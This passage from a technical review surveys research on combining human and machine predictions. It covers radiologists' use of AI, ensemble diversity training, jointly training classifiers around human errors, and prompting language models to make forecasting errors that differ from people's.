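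Agarwal and colleagues fitted several models of how the radiologists revised their estimates. In the best one, the radiologist ignores the dependence between the two readings and gives the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26, against 0.88 for their own. With these weights, the 40% in the example becomes 50%, a smaller error but still in the wrong direction. Models without this neglect could not reproduce the harm from uncertain predictions. This evidence is indirect, because nobody can observe what a radiologist saw in the image, and the researchers had not preregistered this part of the analysis. But unlike distrust alone, neglect can explain moves in the wrong direction, since a person who only underweights the AI moves too little but in the right direction.

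People use AI poorly for different reasons in different settings. Moehring, interviewed in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), describes an experiment in which fact-checkers sometimes overrode AI predictions made with 95% confidence. They did worse than the AI alone on the cases where its confidence was very high, mainly because they were too confident in their own information. The radiologists, by contrast, weighted their own readings about right but neglected the AI's.

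### The wider record

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the person outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed the person.

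Later work with chatbots has mostly agreed with the meta-analysis. On ChatBench, people using GPT-4o did far better than people working without it, but worse than GPT-4o alone, and people using Llama only matched Llama alone. Physicians' lists of diagnoses still improved the diagnostic models' results when a formula combined the two, so the meta-analysis doesn't show that human judgements are worthless when the AI is stronger.

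### Asking for the person's answer first

One response is to record the person's answer before showing them the model's, so that a formula can combine the two whatever the person decides afterwards. Agarwal and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the radiologists' unaided probabilities and the AI's. The combination distinguished patients with a condition from those without it with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. The radiologists gained nothing on average when they combined the same two sources themselves. The 0.88 is slightly too high because the researchers fitted and scored the regression on the same data.

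Having people answer first also makes it possible to measure what assistance changes. In ChatBench, workers who answered first corrected 54% of their wrong answers with the chatbot's help and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. Without a first answer, a correct final answer could mean that the person knew it, learned it from the model or copied it. The estimates of trust for the chatbot users and the radiologists both required judgements from the same person with and without the AI.

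Answering first takes more time, since the person has to work through every case before getting any help, and perhaps look at it again afterwards. Committing to an answer may also make people reluctant to change it. Chang and colleagues kept their second group, which went straight to the chatbot, because they suspected that answering first would alter behaviour. The difference in accuracy between users of the two models was 9 points in that group and 5 among those who answered first. The smaller difference could mean that people who had committed to an answer paid less attention to the model, though other explanations are possible. If so, the procedure partly explains the low trust on ChatBench, because Kong and colleagues used only workers who had answered first. However, Agarwal and colleagues tried several orders and found no sign that order affected the radiologists' accuracy.

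People might also answer differently if they know a formula will merge their answer with the AI's. A radiologist who thinks the chance of cancer is 70% could report 90% if they expect the formula to discount their suspicion. Agarwal and colleagues raise this possibility but leave it for future research.

Even when people answer before seeing an AI's prediction, their answers may not be independent of it if they have learned from that AI. In *Tool and tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) taught 576 medical novices to diagnose lung cancer from scans. Novices who had AI help during training were more accurate afterwards, even without it, but they shared more mistakes with one another than novices who had help only while diagnosing. The study compared the novices' mistakes with one another's, not with the AI's, but if the shared mistakes came from the AI, the novices' unaided answers would share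 its errors too. In a second experiment, by contrast, novices who had AI help during earlier diagnoses later shared fewer mistakes when working alone.

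## Training a classifier around human errors

Researchers trained most of the classifiers described so far to be as accurate as possible on their own, and added the human answers afterwards. A developer who knows which cases people get wrong could instead train a classifier to do well on those, even if it makes more mistakes on cases that people find easy. This would lower the classifier's own accuracy but might raise the accuracy of the combined decision.

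### Teaching networks to disagree

This idea has a longer history with *ensembles*, groups of networks that make a prediction by averaging their outputs. The usual way to build one is to train each network separately. Liu and Yao (1999), in *Ensemble learning via negative correlation*, trained all the networks at once and added a penalty to each network's error to make their mistakes differ. For networks that predict a number, Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, write it as

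error of network i = ½(fᵢ − t)² + λ × (fᵢ − f̄) × Σⱼ≠ᵢ (fⱼ − f̄)

Here fᵢ is the network's prediction, t is the true value, f̄ is the average prediction and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Deviations from an average sum to zero, so the other networks' deviations add up to the negative of this network's deviation. The penalty therefore equals −λ(fᵢ − f̄)², which rewards a network for predictions far from the average.

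Training moves each prediction in the direction opposite to

(fᵢ − t) − λ(fᵢ − f̄)

With λ = 0, this is the network's own error, fᵢ − t. With λ = 1, it is f̄ − t, the error of the group. (The formula treats the average as fixed, a shortcut that only rescales λ.)

Suppose the true value is 10 and two networks predict 12 and 9. If they train separately, the first prediction moves down and the second moves up. With λ = 1, both move down because their average, 10.5, is too high. This brings the average closer to 10 but makes the second network less accurate.

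An identity that Brown and colleagues build on shows what the group gains from such sacrifices:

group's squared error = average squared error of the members − average squared distance from the group's prediction

In the example, this is 2.5 − 2.25 = 0.25. More disagreement improves the group only if the members' own errors grow by less.

Brown and colleagues found significant improvements over training the networks separately. But with λ = 1, the method trains the whole group as if it were one large network, and *Regularized negative correlation learning for neural network ensembles* gives this as the reason the method tends to fit noise in the training data.

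In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) studied nearly 600 ensembles of classifiers. They found that rewarding disagreement helped ensembles of very small networks but harmed ensembles of larger ones. They attribute the harm to large networks being right and confident about most cases. If every member assigns the true label a probability of 99%, the members can disagree more only if some of them do worse. In another comparison, of over 1,000 ensembles, mixing different designs helped slightly, but switching to more powerful networks helped far more, even though those networks disagreed less.

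Training the group directly on its joint prediction can also make it less accurate. In *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) compared joint and separate training for eight network designs on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Joint training lowered accuracy on new images by 4 to 14 percentage points. The networks had learned to shift their outputs in opposite directions, which makes them look diverse but leaves their average unchanged. Joint training may not always fail, since Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Negative Correlation Classification*, report good results from a version of it for deep classifiers.

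A person and a model can't collude in this way, because training changes only the model. But the model can still overfit to chance patterns if it is trained on a small sample of human mistakes.

### Training on the combined prediction

Kerrigan and colleagues applied the confusion-matrix rule to networks that were already trained. A developer could instead apply it during training and compute the loss on the combined prediction, which would train the model around a person without adding an explicit penalty.

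A classifier first computes a score s(j) for each label and then turns the scores into probabilities, with m(j) proportional to e^s(j). Under the rule, the combined probability is

q(j) = φ(h, j) × e^s(j) / Σₖ φ(h, k) × e^s(k)

where φ(h, j) again comes from the person's confusion matrix. The usual training penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label y. For the combined prediction, it is

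−log q(y) = −s(y) − log φ(h, y) + log Σₖ φ(h, k) × e^s(k)

The middle term doesn't depend on the scores. Differentiating the rest with respect to s(j) gives the gradient, which determines how far training moves each score:

gradient for label j = q(j) − 1 if j is the true label, and q(j) otherwise

Ordinary training has the same gradient, except that the model's own probability m(j) replaces q(j). (A temperature other than 1 would only rescale the gradient.) *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) derives the same result for two networks whose scores are added.

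In the earlier example, the model puts 70% on bear, 20% on dog and 10% on cat, and the person answers "dog". The rule then gives bear 16% and dog 80%. The table shows how strongly each kind of training raises the score of the true label.

| True label | Person's answer | Ordinary training | Training on the combined prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Right | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Bear | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.84 |

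If the photograph shows a dog, the model is wrong but the pair is already right, so the push shrinks to a quarter. If it shows a bear, the model is right but its confidence is too low to outweigh the person's answer, so the push almost triples. Training therefore shifts toward the cases the pair still gets wrong.

Training around human errors matters most when the model can't learn everything. Suppose people always classify 60% of a set of slides correctly but can only guess between two labels on the other 40%. A small classifier can learn to judge one of these groups perfectly but must guess on the other. Ordinary training leads it to learn the larger group, which makes it 80% accurate. The pair is also 80% accurate, because neither the person nor the classifier can judge the smaller group. If the classifier learns the smaller group instead, it is only 70% accurate alone, but the pair can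 get every slide right.

A classifier large enough to learn both kinds would not need this help. More generally, with unlimited model capacity and data, ordinary training finds the correct probability of each label given the image. If conditional independence also holds, the confusion-matrix rule turns this into the correct probability given the image and the person's answer, which no other training can improve.

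If a person and a model share evidence, training the model on the combined prediction can offset some of the double counting. In an earlier example, both had the same evidence, which made bear 70% likely, and the person answered "bear" 70% of the time. With the 80% and 20% confusion matrix, the rule's probability for bear averages 74%. Training on the combined prediction would lower the model's own probability for bear from 70% to 63% and bring the average back to 70%. But the decision would still follow the person's answer every time, so accuracy would stay at 58%.

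### Galaxies and tumour slides

Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, tried joint training with real human answers. In their form of delegation, the system either answers each case alone or incurs a penalty c to see a person's answer first. They measured its total loss, which is the error rate plus the average penalty for asking. With c = 0.1, asking ten times adds as much to the loss as one wrong answer.

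The fixed method trains a classifier to be accurate by itself, then learns when to ask a human, without changing the classifier. The joint method trains the classifier and the asking policy together. Each method has two versions. One learns directly from a case's features whether to ask. The other calculates the *value of information*, which is how much a human answer would improve the decision on average. To do this, it estimates the probability of each label, of each human answer, and of each label once the answer is known.

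For example, suppose a classifier gives "bear" a 70% probability, and the person says "bear" for 80% of bears and 20% of dogs. If the system doesn't ask the person, it is right 70% of the time. If it asks, it should follow the person's answer either way, and it will be right 80% of the time. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the penalty for asking is below 0.1. If the classifier instead gives "bear" a 90% probability, neither answer would change the decision, so asking has no benefit.

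A yes-or-no decision to ask gives training no gradual signal to follow, so the joint method replaces it with a fraction q between 0 and 1. In the simpler version, training penalises errors in the blend

q × person's answer + (1 − q) × classifier's probabilities

and adds a charge of c × q for asking. When q is close to 1, the classifier's probabilities hardly affect the blend. Training therefore concentrates on the cases that the classifier will have to decide alone. The joint value-of-information version uses the same kind of blend.

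The researchers tested the methods on two tasks. The first was to sort images of galaxies into five classes. It used data from Galaxy Zoo, a volunteer project, with 10,000 cases for training and 4,000 for testing. The human answer came from one volunteer, and the consensus of more than 30 volunteers served as the truth, so an error that most volunteers shared would count as correct.

The second task was to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, on slides from the CAMELYON16 competition. A pathologist with unlimited time supplied the true diagnosis for each slide. The human answers came from a panel of pathologists working under realistic time pressure. The panel judged only 127 slides, and another 270 without panel answers helped to pretrain the models. A large image network first marked the suspicious areas of each slide, and a small classifier then used measurements such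 as the size of the largest area.

The table shows how much joint training reduced the total loss of the value-of-information version, compared with fixed training. The average and the range cover asking costs from 0 to 0.2.

| Task | Size of classifier | Average reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies | One layer | 38.9% | 21.8% to 73.3% |
| Galaxies | Two layers, 50 hidden units | 9.0% | 2.1% to 14.0% |
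| Galaxies | Two layers, 100 hidden units | 8.9% | −1.1% to 13.5% |
| Tumour slides | One layer | 4.5% | −3.1% to 10.4% |
| Tumour slides | Two layers, 20 hidden units | 1.8% | 0.3% to 2.7% |
| Tumour slides | Two layers, 50 hidden units | 0.03% | 0.0% to 2.3% |

These gains are percentages of the loss, not percentage points of accuracy. They shrink as the classifier grows, and the average gain is practically zero for the largest classifier on the slides. The simpler version that learned directly when to ask mostly showed the same pattern on the slides, where joint training helped by up to 15% with 20 hidden units and not at all with 50. On the galaxies, however, joint training helped this version more with two layers (29%) than with one (10% to 15%), so classifier size can't be the whole explanation.

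Joint training also helped more when some mistakes were worse than others. When a missed cancer counted as twice as bad as a false alarm, the average gain for the largest value-of-information classifier rose from almost nothing to 1.7%.

The shift in the classifier's errors is clearest on the pathology slides. The researchers fitted a decision tree, a series of simple yes-or-no splits, to find where the pathologists went wrong. Using only two measurements, the tree picked out a tenth of the slides, which contained over 68% of the human errors. On those slides, the fixed classifier had an error rate of 0.29 and the jointly trained one made no errors. But the jointly trained classifier made more errors than the fixed one on a group of slides that the pathologists judged almost perfectly.

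Training around people is meant to produce this pattern, but it reduced the total loss by only about 2%. The pattern also comes from few cases. A tenth of 127 slides is about 13, so an error rate of 0.29 is roughly four slides. Some of the differences between the methods were not statistically significant on the slides, though all were significant on the galaxies.

The galaxy data provide a stronger example of a classifier that is less accurate alone but produces better results with human help. On one of the five classes, the jointly trained classifier made more errors than the fixed one when used alone, but fewer when it could query volunteers. It queried them slightly more often, but according to Wilder and colleagues, this doesn't fully explain the result.

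### How much can joint training gain?

Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, proved limits on the difference between joint training and training in stages. They study plain delegation with yes-or-no labels, where a second model, the *rejector*, decides whether the classifier or the person handles a case.

The limits depend on a standard measure of a model's flexibility, the *VC dimension*. This is the largest number of cases for which some version of the model can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers. A straight line dividing points on a plane has a VC dimension of 3. If d_C is the VC dimension of the classifier and d_R that of the rejector, then

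1 / (d_C + 1) ≤ worst-case gap ≤ d_R / d_C

The gap is the most extra error that training in stages can cause, across all tasks and people. The lower limit on the gap applies to any design of the two models. The upper limit applies to the best design with the given VC dimensions, so a poor design could have a larger gap.

With a straight-line classifier, staged training therefore loses at least 25 percentage points of accuracy for some task and person. With a classifier whose VC dimension is 99, the worst-case loss is only guaranteed to be at least 1 point. If the rejector is a straight line, a good design keeps the gap to at most about 3 points. These are extremes, and an ordinary task may show no gap. But they support the main pattern in the experiments of Wilder and colleagues, where the gain over staged training was usually smaller when the classifier was more flexible.

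Charusaie and colleagues point out that even when the gap is small and the classifier can be trained without knowing the person's record, the best system may still hand many cases to that person.

Joint training also needs data that is harder to collect, because each case must have both a true label and the person's answer. Staged training can build the classifier from any labelled case and use the person's answers only to learn when to delegate. A hospital with a million labelled scans might have a particular radiologist's independent reading of only a few hundred. Charusaie and colleagues show that when human answers are scarce and the model can represent the best possible classifier, staged training can have the better error guarantee.

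### Complementary models with simulated people

Two papers from 2026 trained newer image classifiers to complement people, but both tested them with simulated human answers.

Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, studied assistance, where the person sees the model's recommendation and makes the final decision. They used photographs of five everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and five dog breeds, which people often confuse. They simulated the human answers by sampling from confusion matrices based on 4,644 labels for 500 images, and the simulated answers were right 65.1% of the time.

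In the simulation, people keep their own answer when they are confident. Otherwise, they accept the model's recommendation with a probability that depends on their trust in the model, which equals the share of their confident answers that it agrees with. A model that specialises in dog breeds and does badly on everyday objects therefore loses trust, and people follow it less often on dog breeds, where it could help.

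| Model | Model alone | Team with simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained on all images | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Complementary, trained mainly where people are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Trained on the team's result | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two specialists, showing the more confident one's answer | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The complementary model was almost nine points less accurate than the standard model, and using it raised the team's accuracy by less than one point. That team was about as accurate as the standard model alone. Training directly on the team's result worked a little better, lowering the model's accuracy by about five points and raising the team's by almost two.

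The last row combines the complementary model with one that imitates people where they are confident. This combination produced the best team, but the two models without any people were 7.5 points more accurate than that team. Amin, Yin and Khanna had stopped training the models at roughly human accuracy to leave room for people to contribute. The experiment shows that a less accurate model can be a slightly better assistant, but limiting the training created much of the room for people to help.

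*L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2026) uses a rule to make the final decision. The method sorts past labellers into groups with similar confusions, such as mistaking horses for deer, and trains a separate model for each group. Each model takes both the image and the person's label as inputs. A new user labels a small set of test images, and the method assigns the user to the closest group. It accepts only users who are less accurate than the image classifier on those images.

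On CIFAR-10H, the set of everyday photographs that Kerrigan and colleagues used, 2,022 of 2,571 simulated users met this condition. These users were right 94.0% of the time on average, the image classifier 97.1%, and the combination 99.3%. Accuracy improved for every one of these users. The paper also reports large gains on three other datasets, but its breakdown of who was right on them implies accuracies that differ from those in its main results.

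Even the CIFAR-10H result probably overstates what real people would add. Pitawela and colleagues estimated a confusion matrix for each real labeller and drew new test labels from it. These labels depend only on the true category, so the simulated users' errors are conditionally independent of the classifier's, which may not be true of real people's errors. The simulated users and the classifier were both wrong on 0.22% of the images, close to the 0.17% expected by chance.

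It also makes it hard to judge how much the special training contributes. If the labels are conditionally independent, the ordinary confusion-matrix rule would already be the best way to combine a person with a well-trained, calibrated classifier. The paper's main comparison covers ten other methods but not this rule.

### What a lower correlation is worth

Adding random noise to the model's output would lower its correlation with human errors, but it wouldn't improve the combined decision. A useful change has to replace the evidence that the model shares with the person. The table uses the Gaussian formula for two correlated predictors to compare these two kinds of change. Each row pairs a model with a person who is 80% accurate on a two-label task.

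| Model | Model alone | Latent correlation with the person | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 0.5 | 83.4% |
| Ordinary, with random noise added | 70% | 0.31 | 81.2% |
| Retrained, half the correlation | 75% | 0.25 | 83.4% |
| Retrained, no correlation | 70% | 0 | 83.9% |
| Retrained, no correlation and no loss of accuracy | 80% | 0 | 88.3% |

Noise reduces the correlation from 0.5 to 0.31, but it also lowers the pair's accuracy by two points. Even if retraining removes the correlation completely, the pair gains only half a point if the model's own accuracy drops by ten. If the model's accuracy falls below about 69%, the pair does worse than before. Trading accuracy for lower correlation is therefore worthwhile only if the correlation falls much faster than the accuracy. This could happen on the tumour slides because the human errors were concentrated in a small, recognisable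 group.

The result in the bottom row is impossible if the model already extracts everything that the inputs reveal and the person knows nothing more, because no pair can then be more accurate than that model alone. Any retraining that makes the model err on different cases then lowers its accuracy, and the person can at best make up for the loss. Low correlation with human errors is therefore a poor training target by itself. The accuracy of the combined decision is a better target because it reflects both the benefit of different errors and the harm from additional ones.

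This changes when the person has information the model lacks. Kong and colleagues prove that a person who weighs the evidence perfectly improves on the AI unless the AI already has all of the person's evidence. But the model often doesn't need retraining for the pair to use the person's private information. If a doctor knows only the patient's history and a model sees only the scan, an ordinary calibrated model may already be the right one to combine with the doctor's judgment. Retraining can help more when the doctor also looks at the scan, because a model trained on the combined prediction can adjust for the information they share.

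Training around human errors can also help when a model can't master the task because it is too small or has too few examples. Such a model will make mistakes somewhere, and it is better for training to leave them on cases where people are reliable. The small classifiers of Wilder and colleagues had this limitation. A much larger model may have it too if the task is hard enough, but the developer would then need many human answers to learn where people fail. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* calls for training objectives of this kind for language models, after prompts rarely produced the required errors in its forecasting tests.

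## Asking language models to err differently from people

People who want a useful second opinion from a language model usually can't retrain it, but they can ask it to look for what human experts overlook or to correct for the experts' usual mistakes. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, a 2026 conference paper, Byun and Wilder tested several such instructions. They also worked out how human and model errors would have to differ to guarantee a gain for someone who doesn't know how good the model is.

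### When the model's quality is unknown

Fitting weights or recalibrating a model requires past cases with true answers. A scientist deciding which experiment to run may have hardly any. A model can forecast the results of a thousand possible experiments in an afternoon, but checking those forecasts means running the experiments. Byun and Wilder assume that the scientist knows how accurate their own forecasts are and can see how closely the model's forecasts follow their own. The scientist doesn't know how closely the model's forecasts follow the truth, but is willing to assume some minimum.

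Peng and colleagues proved that calibration alone cannot guarantee that a fixed rule helps, so the scientist needs a further assumption. A guarantee here means that the combined forecast has a lower mean squared error than the scientist's own for every level of model quality the scientist considers possible.

Write t for the true result, h for the scientist's best forecast and m for the model's, all measured as deviations from their averages. The simplest rule adds a fraction b of the model's forecast, giving h + b × m. This changes the mean squared error by

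b² × Var(m) − 2b × (Cov(m, t) − Cov(m, h))

Var(m), the variance of the model's forecasts, measures how widely they vary. A covariance measures how much two quantities vary together. The first term shrinks faster than the second as b gets smaller, so a small positive weight helps whenever the model's covariance with the truth is larger than its covariance with the scientist's forecasts.

Suppose the true results have a variance of 4. The scientist's forecasts have a variance of 2 and a mean squared error of 2. The model's forecasts have a variance of 4, and their covariance with the truth is 1 if the model is poor and 2.5 if it is good. The scientist doesn't know which it is. The table shows what happens when the scientist adds a quarter of the model's forecast to their own.

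| Covariance between the two forecasts | Model | Correlation between errors | Mean squared error, scientist alone | Mean squared error, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Poor | −0.26 | 2 | 1.75 |
| 0 | Good | −0.80 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | Poor | 0.52 | 2 | 2.50 |
| 1.5 | Good | 0.16 | 2 | 1.75 |

A forecast error has a direction as well as a size. The third column gives the correlation between the two forecasts given the truth, which is zero under conditional independence. This is a different quantity from the error correlation for right and wrong answers.

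When the two forecasts are unrelated, as in the top two rows, the rule lowers the error whether the model is good or poor. When their covariance is 1.5, the rule lowers the error with the good model but raises it with the poor one. No single weight helps in both cases, because the good model needs a positive weight and the poor one a negative weight. If the scientist knew that the model was poor, subtracting an eighth of its forecast would lower the error from 2 to 1.94. So when the joint behaviour of the forecasts is known, combining them can lower the error even if their errors are positively correlated, unless the model's forecast adds nothing to the person's.

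A model's forecasts can resemble a person's because both follow the truth or because both make the same mistakes. If their errors are not positively correlated, shared mistakes cannot explain the resemblance. Byun and Wilder prove that giving the model's forecasts some positive weight always helps in that case, provided they have at least a minimum positive covariance with the truth. This condition is necessary because a model that reversed the person's forecasts would have perfectly opposite errors but add no information.

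Their theorem also allows some positive correlation, up to a limit:

covariance of the errors < model's minimum covariance with the truth × share of noise in the person's forecasts

In the example, half the variance of the scientist's forecasts is noise, so the limit on error covariance is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The poor model in the third row has an error covariance of 1, which exceeds this limit. The limit falls as the person becomes more accurate. In simulations with a correlation of 0.8, the guaranteed rule helped only when the person's forecasts were noisier than the model's. Byun and Wilder describe relying on a model in such cases as a step towards automation, because that reliance reflects the person's weakness.

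Assuming that a person and a model share no errors can be a strong assumption about the model's quality. If their forecasts have a covariance of 1.5 and they share no errors, all of that covariance must come from both forecasts tracking the truth. In the example, this requires a covariance of 3 between the model and the truth, so the model would have to be better than the good model in the table.

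The guarantee extends to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to fund an experiment. The rule overturns a decision not to fund only if the lowest plausible chance of success justifies the cost, and a decision to fund only if the highest plausible chance does not. This caution is necessary because an encouraging forecast can lower the estimated chance of success. Suppose an experiment succeeds only if the effect exceeds 3, and the scientist expects 0 with a standard deviation of 2, which gives a 6.7% chance. If the model's forecast raises the expected effect to 0.3 but narrows the standard deviation to 1.5, the chance falls to 3.6%.

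### How closely human and model forecasts err together

Byun and Wilder measured the correlation between people's errors and models' errors on two sets of forecasts. The first set covered 181 ForecastBench questions about the probability of future events, all with expert human forecasts and known outcomes. The second covered 43 survey experiments from the Time-Sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS) programme, for which people and models had predicted the effect sizes. With ordinary prompts, the correlation on ForecastBench was 0.963 for GPT-5. On TESS, it was 0.216 for the smaller GPT-5-mini.

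The ForecastBench correlation may be inflated. The human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514 and the model's had 0.451, although always answering 50% would score 0.25. Expert forecasters should do far better than 0.25, so there may have been a problem in how the researchers matched or scored the forecasts. Any such problem would affect both the human and model results and raise the correlation.

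Even without a problem in the data, measuring errors as the difference between forecasts and yes-or-no outcomes tends to produce high correlations between forecasters' errors. Two forecasters who correctly give a coin toss a 50% chance will always be off by half, in the same direction, though neither has made a mistake. Similarly, if two calibrated forecasters each have a mean squared error of 0.18 on questions of which half resolve "yes", their errors have a correlation of 0.72 even when their forecasts are independent given the outcome. A high correlation between these errors is therefore weak evidence of the shared mistakes that the theorem concerns.

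### Twelve attempts to change the correlation

The prompts took three approaches. Some asked the model to predict human errors and correct for them, in one case adjusting its forecast by double the expected error. Others asked it to reason differently from its own first attempt, from a person's written explanation, or from forecasters in general. The last of these told the model to be unreasonable and go in the opposite direction from typical forecasters. The rest withheld background information that people had seen.

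Byun and Wilder tried seven prompts on ForecastBench but only five on TESS, which lacked the human explanations and background text that the other two prompts required. The table shows the prompts for which they give full results. The TESS errors are in thousandths, and the human forecasts alone had an error of 5.24 after a linear correction.

| Prompt | ForecastBench: correlation | ForecastBench: model's error | TESS: correlation | TESS: model's error | TESS: combined error |
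|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.963 | 0.451 | 0.216 | 28.5 | 5.10 |
| Correct human errors | 0.995 | 0.506 | 0.175 | 23.0 | 5.20 |
| Contrarian | 0.498 | 0.216 | −0.338 | 35.1 | 4.90 |
| Differ from its own first reasoning | 0.966 | 0.461 | 0.213 | 18.5 | 5.19 |
| Differ from a person's reasoning | 0.985 | 0.453 | – | – | – |
| Withhold background | 0.967 | 0.439 | – | – | – |

Only the contrarian prompt on TESS turned the correlation negative. It made the model less accurate but the combined forecast more accurate, as the theory predicts. Combining forecasts lowered the human error by 6.5% with the contrarian prompt and by 2.7% with the ordinary one. The difference is small, comes from 43 experiments, was reported without a confidence interval, and is the best result of several attempts.

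The other TESS results don't follow a simple pattern. Two prompts made the model more accurate and slightly lowered the correlation, yet their combinations did worse than the ordinary prompt's. On ForecastBench, no prompt improved the combination by more than 0.001. The contrarian prompt also halved the model's error there, which is a strange result of asking a model to be unreasonable and another reason to doubt those data.

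Asking the model to correct human errors on ForecastBench made its errors more like people's. The prompt included a summary of the human forecasts, and the model's accuracy moved almost to the human level, so it probably stayed close to the forecasts it was supposed to correct. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people who were shown a model's candidate answers similarly moved closer to the model.

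### Learning the relationship from past outcomes

A positive correlation is much less of an obstacle when past outcomes are available. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, studied 4,974 yes-or-no questions that already had a forecast from a prediction market, a crowd of forecasters or a statistical model. They asked four openly available language models to forecast the same questions without seeing the existing forecast or searching for information.

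For a single model, let d be the model's forecast minus the existing one, and e the existing forecast minus the outcome. The best adjustment moves the existing forecast towards the model's by a fraction

λ = −average(d × e) / average(d²)

and lowers the mean squared error by average(d × e)² / average(d²). The model helps if it tends to be lower when the existing forecast is too high, and higher when it is too low. Suppose a market gives an interest-rate cut a 70% chance and a model gives it 55%. If past questions yield a λ of 0.2, the combined forecast is 67%.

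Tiwari and colleagues learned separate weights for each source of forecasts and pulled them towards shared weights when a source had little history. After calibration, the best language model's error was 25% higher than that of the existing forecasts. Adding the four models to those forecasts still lowered the error by 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.80% to 4.90%). The gain was similar on a later set of 1,173 questions, but its confidence interval included zero.

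The models contributed least where many people had taken part. Their combined weight averaged 0.20 for the markets and crowds with the fewest participants and 0.03 for those with the most. A large crowd may already have used most of the information behind a model's forecast, though questions with more participants may also differ in other ways.

Showing a model the existing forecast roughly halved the improvement it could provide, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. A simple precaution is to get the model's prediction before showing it what people think. This preserves any difference between the model's predictions and people's, without requiring the model to identify where people go wrong.

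Learned weights may not carry over to new topics. Byun and Wilder fitted a combination on all TESS topics but one and applied it to the remaining topic. On immigration attitudes, its error was about six times that of a combination fitted to that topic. On agenda setting, the two errors were practically the same. The comparison doesn't show whether the transferred combination still improved on people alone. Some of the extra error may come from differences in average effect between topics, because the combination included a constant.

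### Errors that models share with one another

Adding a second language model is easier than trying to make the first one err differently from people, but it helps little if the two models make the same errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlation between pairs of models' errors averaged 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

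Three models with this correlation count as about 1.2 independent models under the formula for equivalent sources (3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77)). Spiro gives 1.3. This number is a fair guide to the benefit of simply averaging their forecasts. It is a weaker guide to shared mistakes, because Spiro measures errors as differences between forecasts and yes-or-no outcomes. The models' mean squared errors were between 0.16 and 0.18, so much of the correlation could come from questions that nobody could predict with certainty.

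Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, used 113 Metaculus questions to test all 101 permitted ways of dividing five forecasts among five newer models. The best combination took two forecasts from a model fine-tuned for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was third in accuracy by itself, but its forecasts differed more from those of the other general-purpose models. Excluding it lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, since each could largely replace the other.

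The sizes of these losses are uncertain because Aitchison and colleagues chose and scored the groups on the same questions. Their measure of difference also compares forecasts with each other, regardless of whether they are right. Still, the result is consistent with *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer and when they are more accurate.

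None of this determines how closely a model's errors match a person's. Three models could make almost identical mistakes that people rarely make, and then combining a person's predictions with those of any one model might work well. If people often make the same mistakes as the models, adding any of the models would help less.

### Why human and model errors might overlap

Spiro found some evidence that the models' biases resemble people's. Spiro compared how far the models and the Metaculus community overestimated the chance of "yes" in five subject areas. For questions resolved before the release of ChatGPT, when few people could have consulted a chatbot, the two sets of overestimates had a correlation of 0.87. On technology questions, both overestimated by 25 percentage points on average.

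With only five subject areas, however, chance could produce a correlation this strong about one time in twenty, and the technology average is based on 16 questions. The correlation was −0.28 for questions resolved later, but that change could also be due to chance. Even if people and models have a similar average bias in a subject, they may err on different questions.

Two studies of reasoning also make it less plausible that people's and models' errors are unrelated, though neither shows that a model and a person fail on the same cases to the same degree. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing a single word in an everyday problem could make both people and models more or less accurate. For 15 of 22 combinations of problem type and format, one model's answers correlated with individual people's as closely as people's did with each other's. *Synthesizing symbolic models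 of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) reports that models and people make similar kinds of error in similar proportions, although task order affected models less than people.

The cause of the resemblance is uncertain. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may pick up widespread misconceptions along with the facts. Spiro suggests that this explains the matching biases, but didn't test it by changing a model's training text. The correlation between models might come from shared training text too, but also from similar network designs or similar training on human ratings.

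Training on human ratings could strengthen the effect. If most raters believe a myth, they may mark down a reply that contradicts it, and a model trained on those ratings will learn to repeat it. Comparing one model's errors with people's before and after such training would test this. The results could differ by subject, because raters can check some answers but must rely on their impressions for others.

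Forecasting offers a more direct example of training towards human judgements. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) found that a model learned better from prices on busy prediction markets than from outcomes. An outcome is only yes or no, so it is a noisy signal of how likely the event was, while a price gives a probability. But a model that learns to reproduce prices will presumably also learn the market's mistakes. Its forecasts could then become more accurate but add less when combined with the market's.

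### Training a language model to add what people miss

No published work from 2026 appears to train a language model directly to make different errors from people. The closest attempts reward models either for providing information that an earlier judgement missed or for differing from other models.

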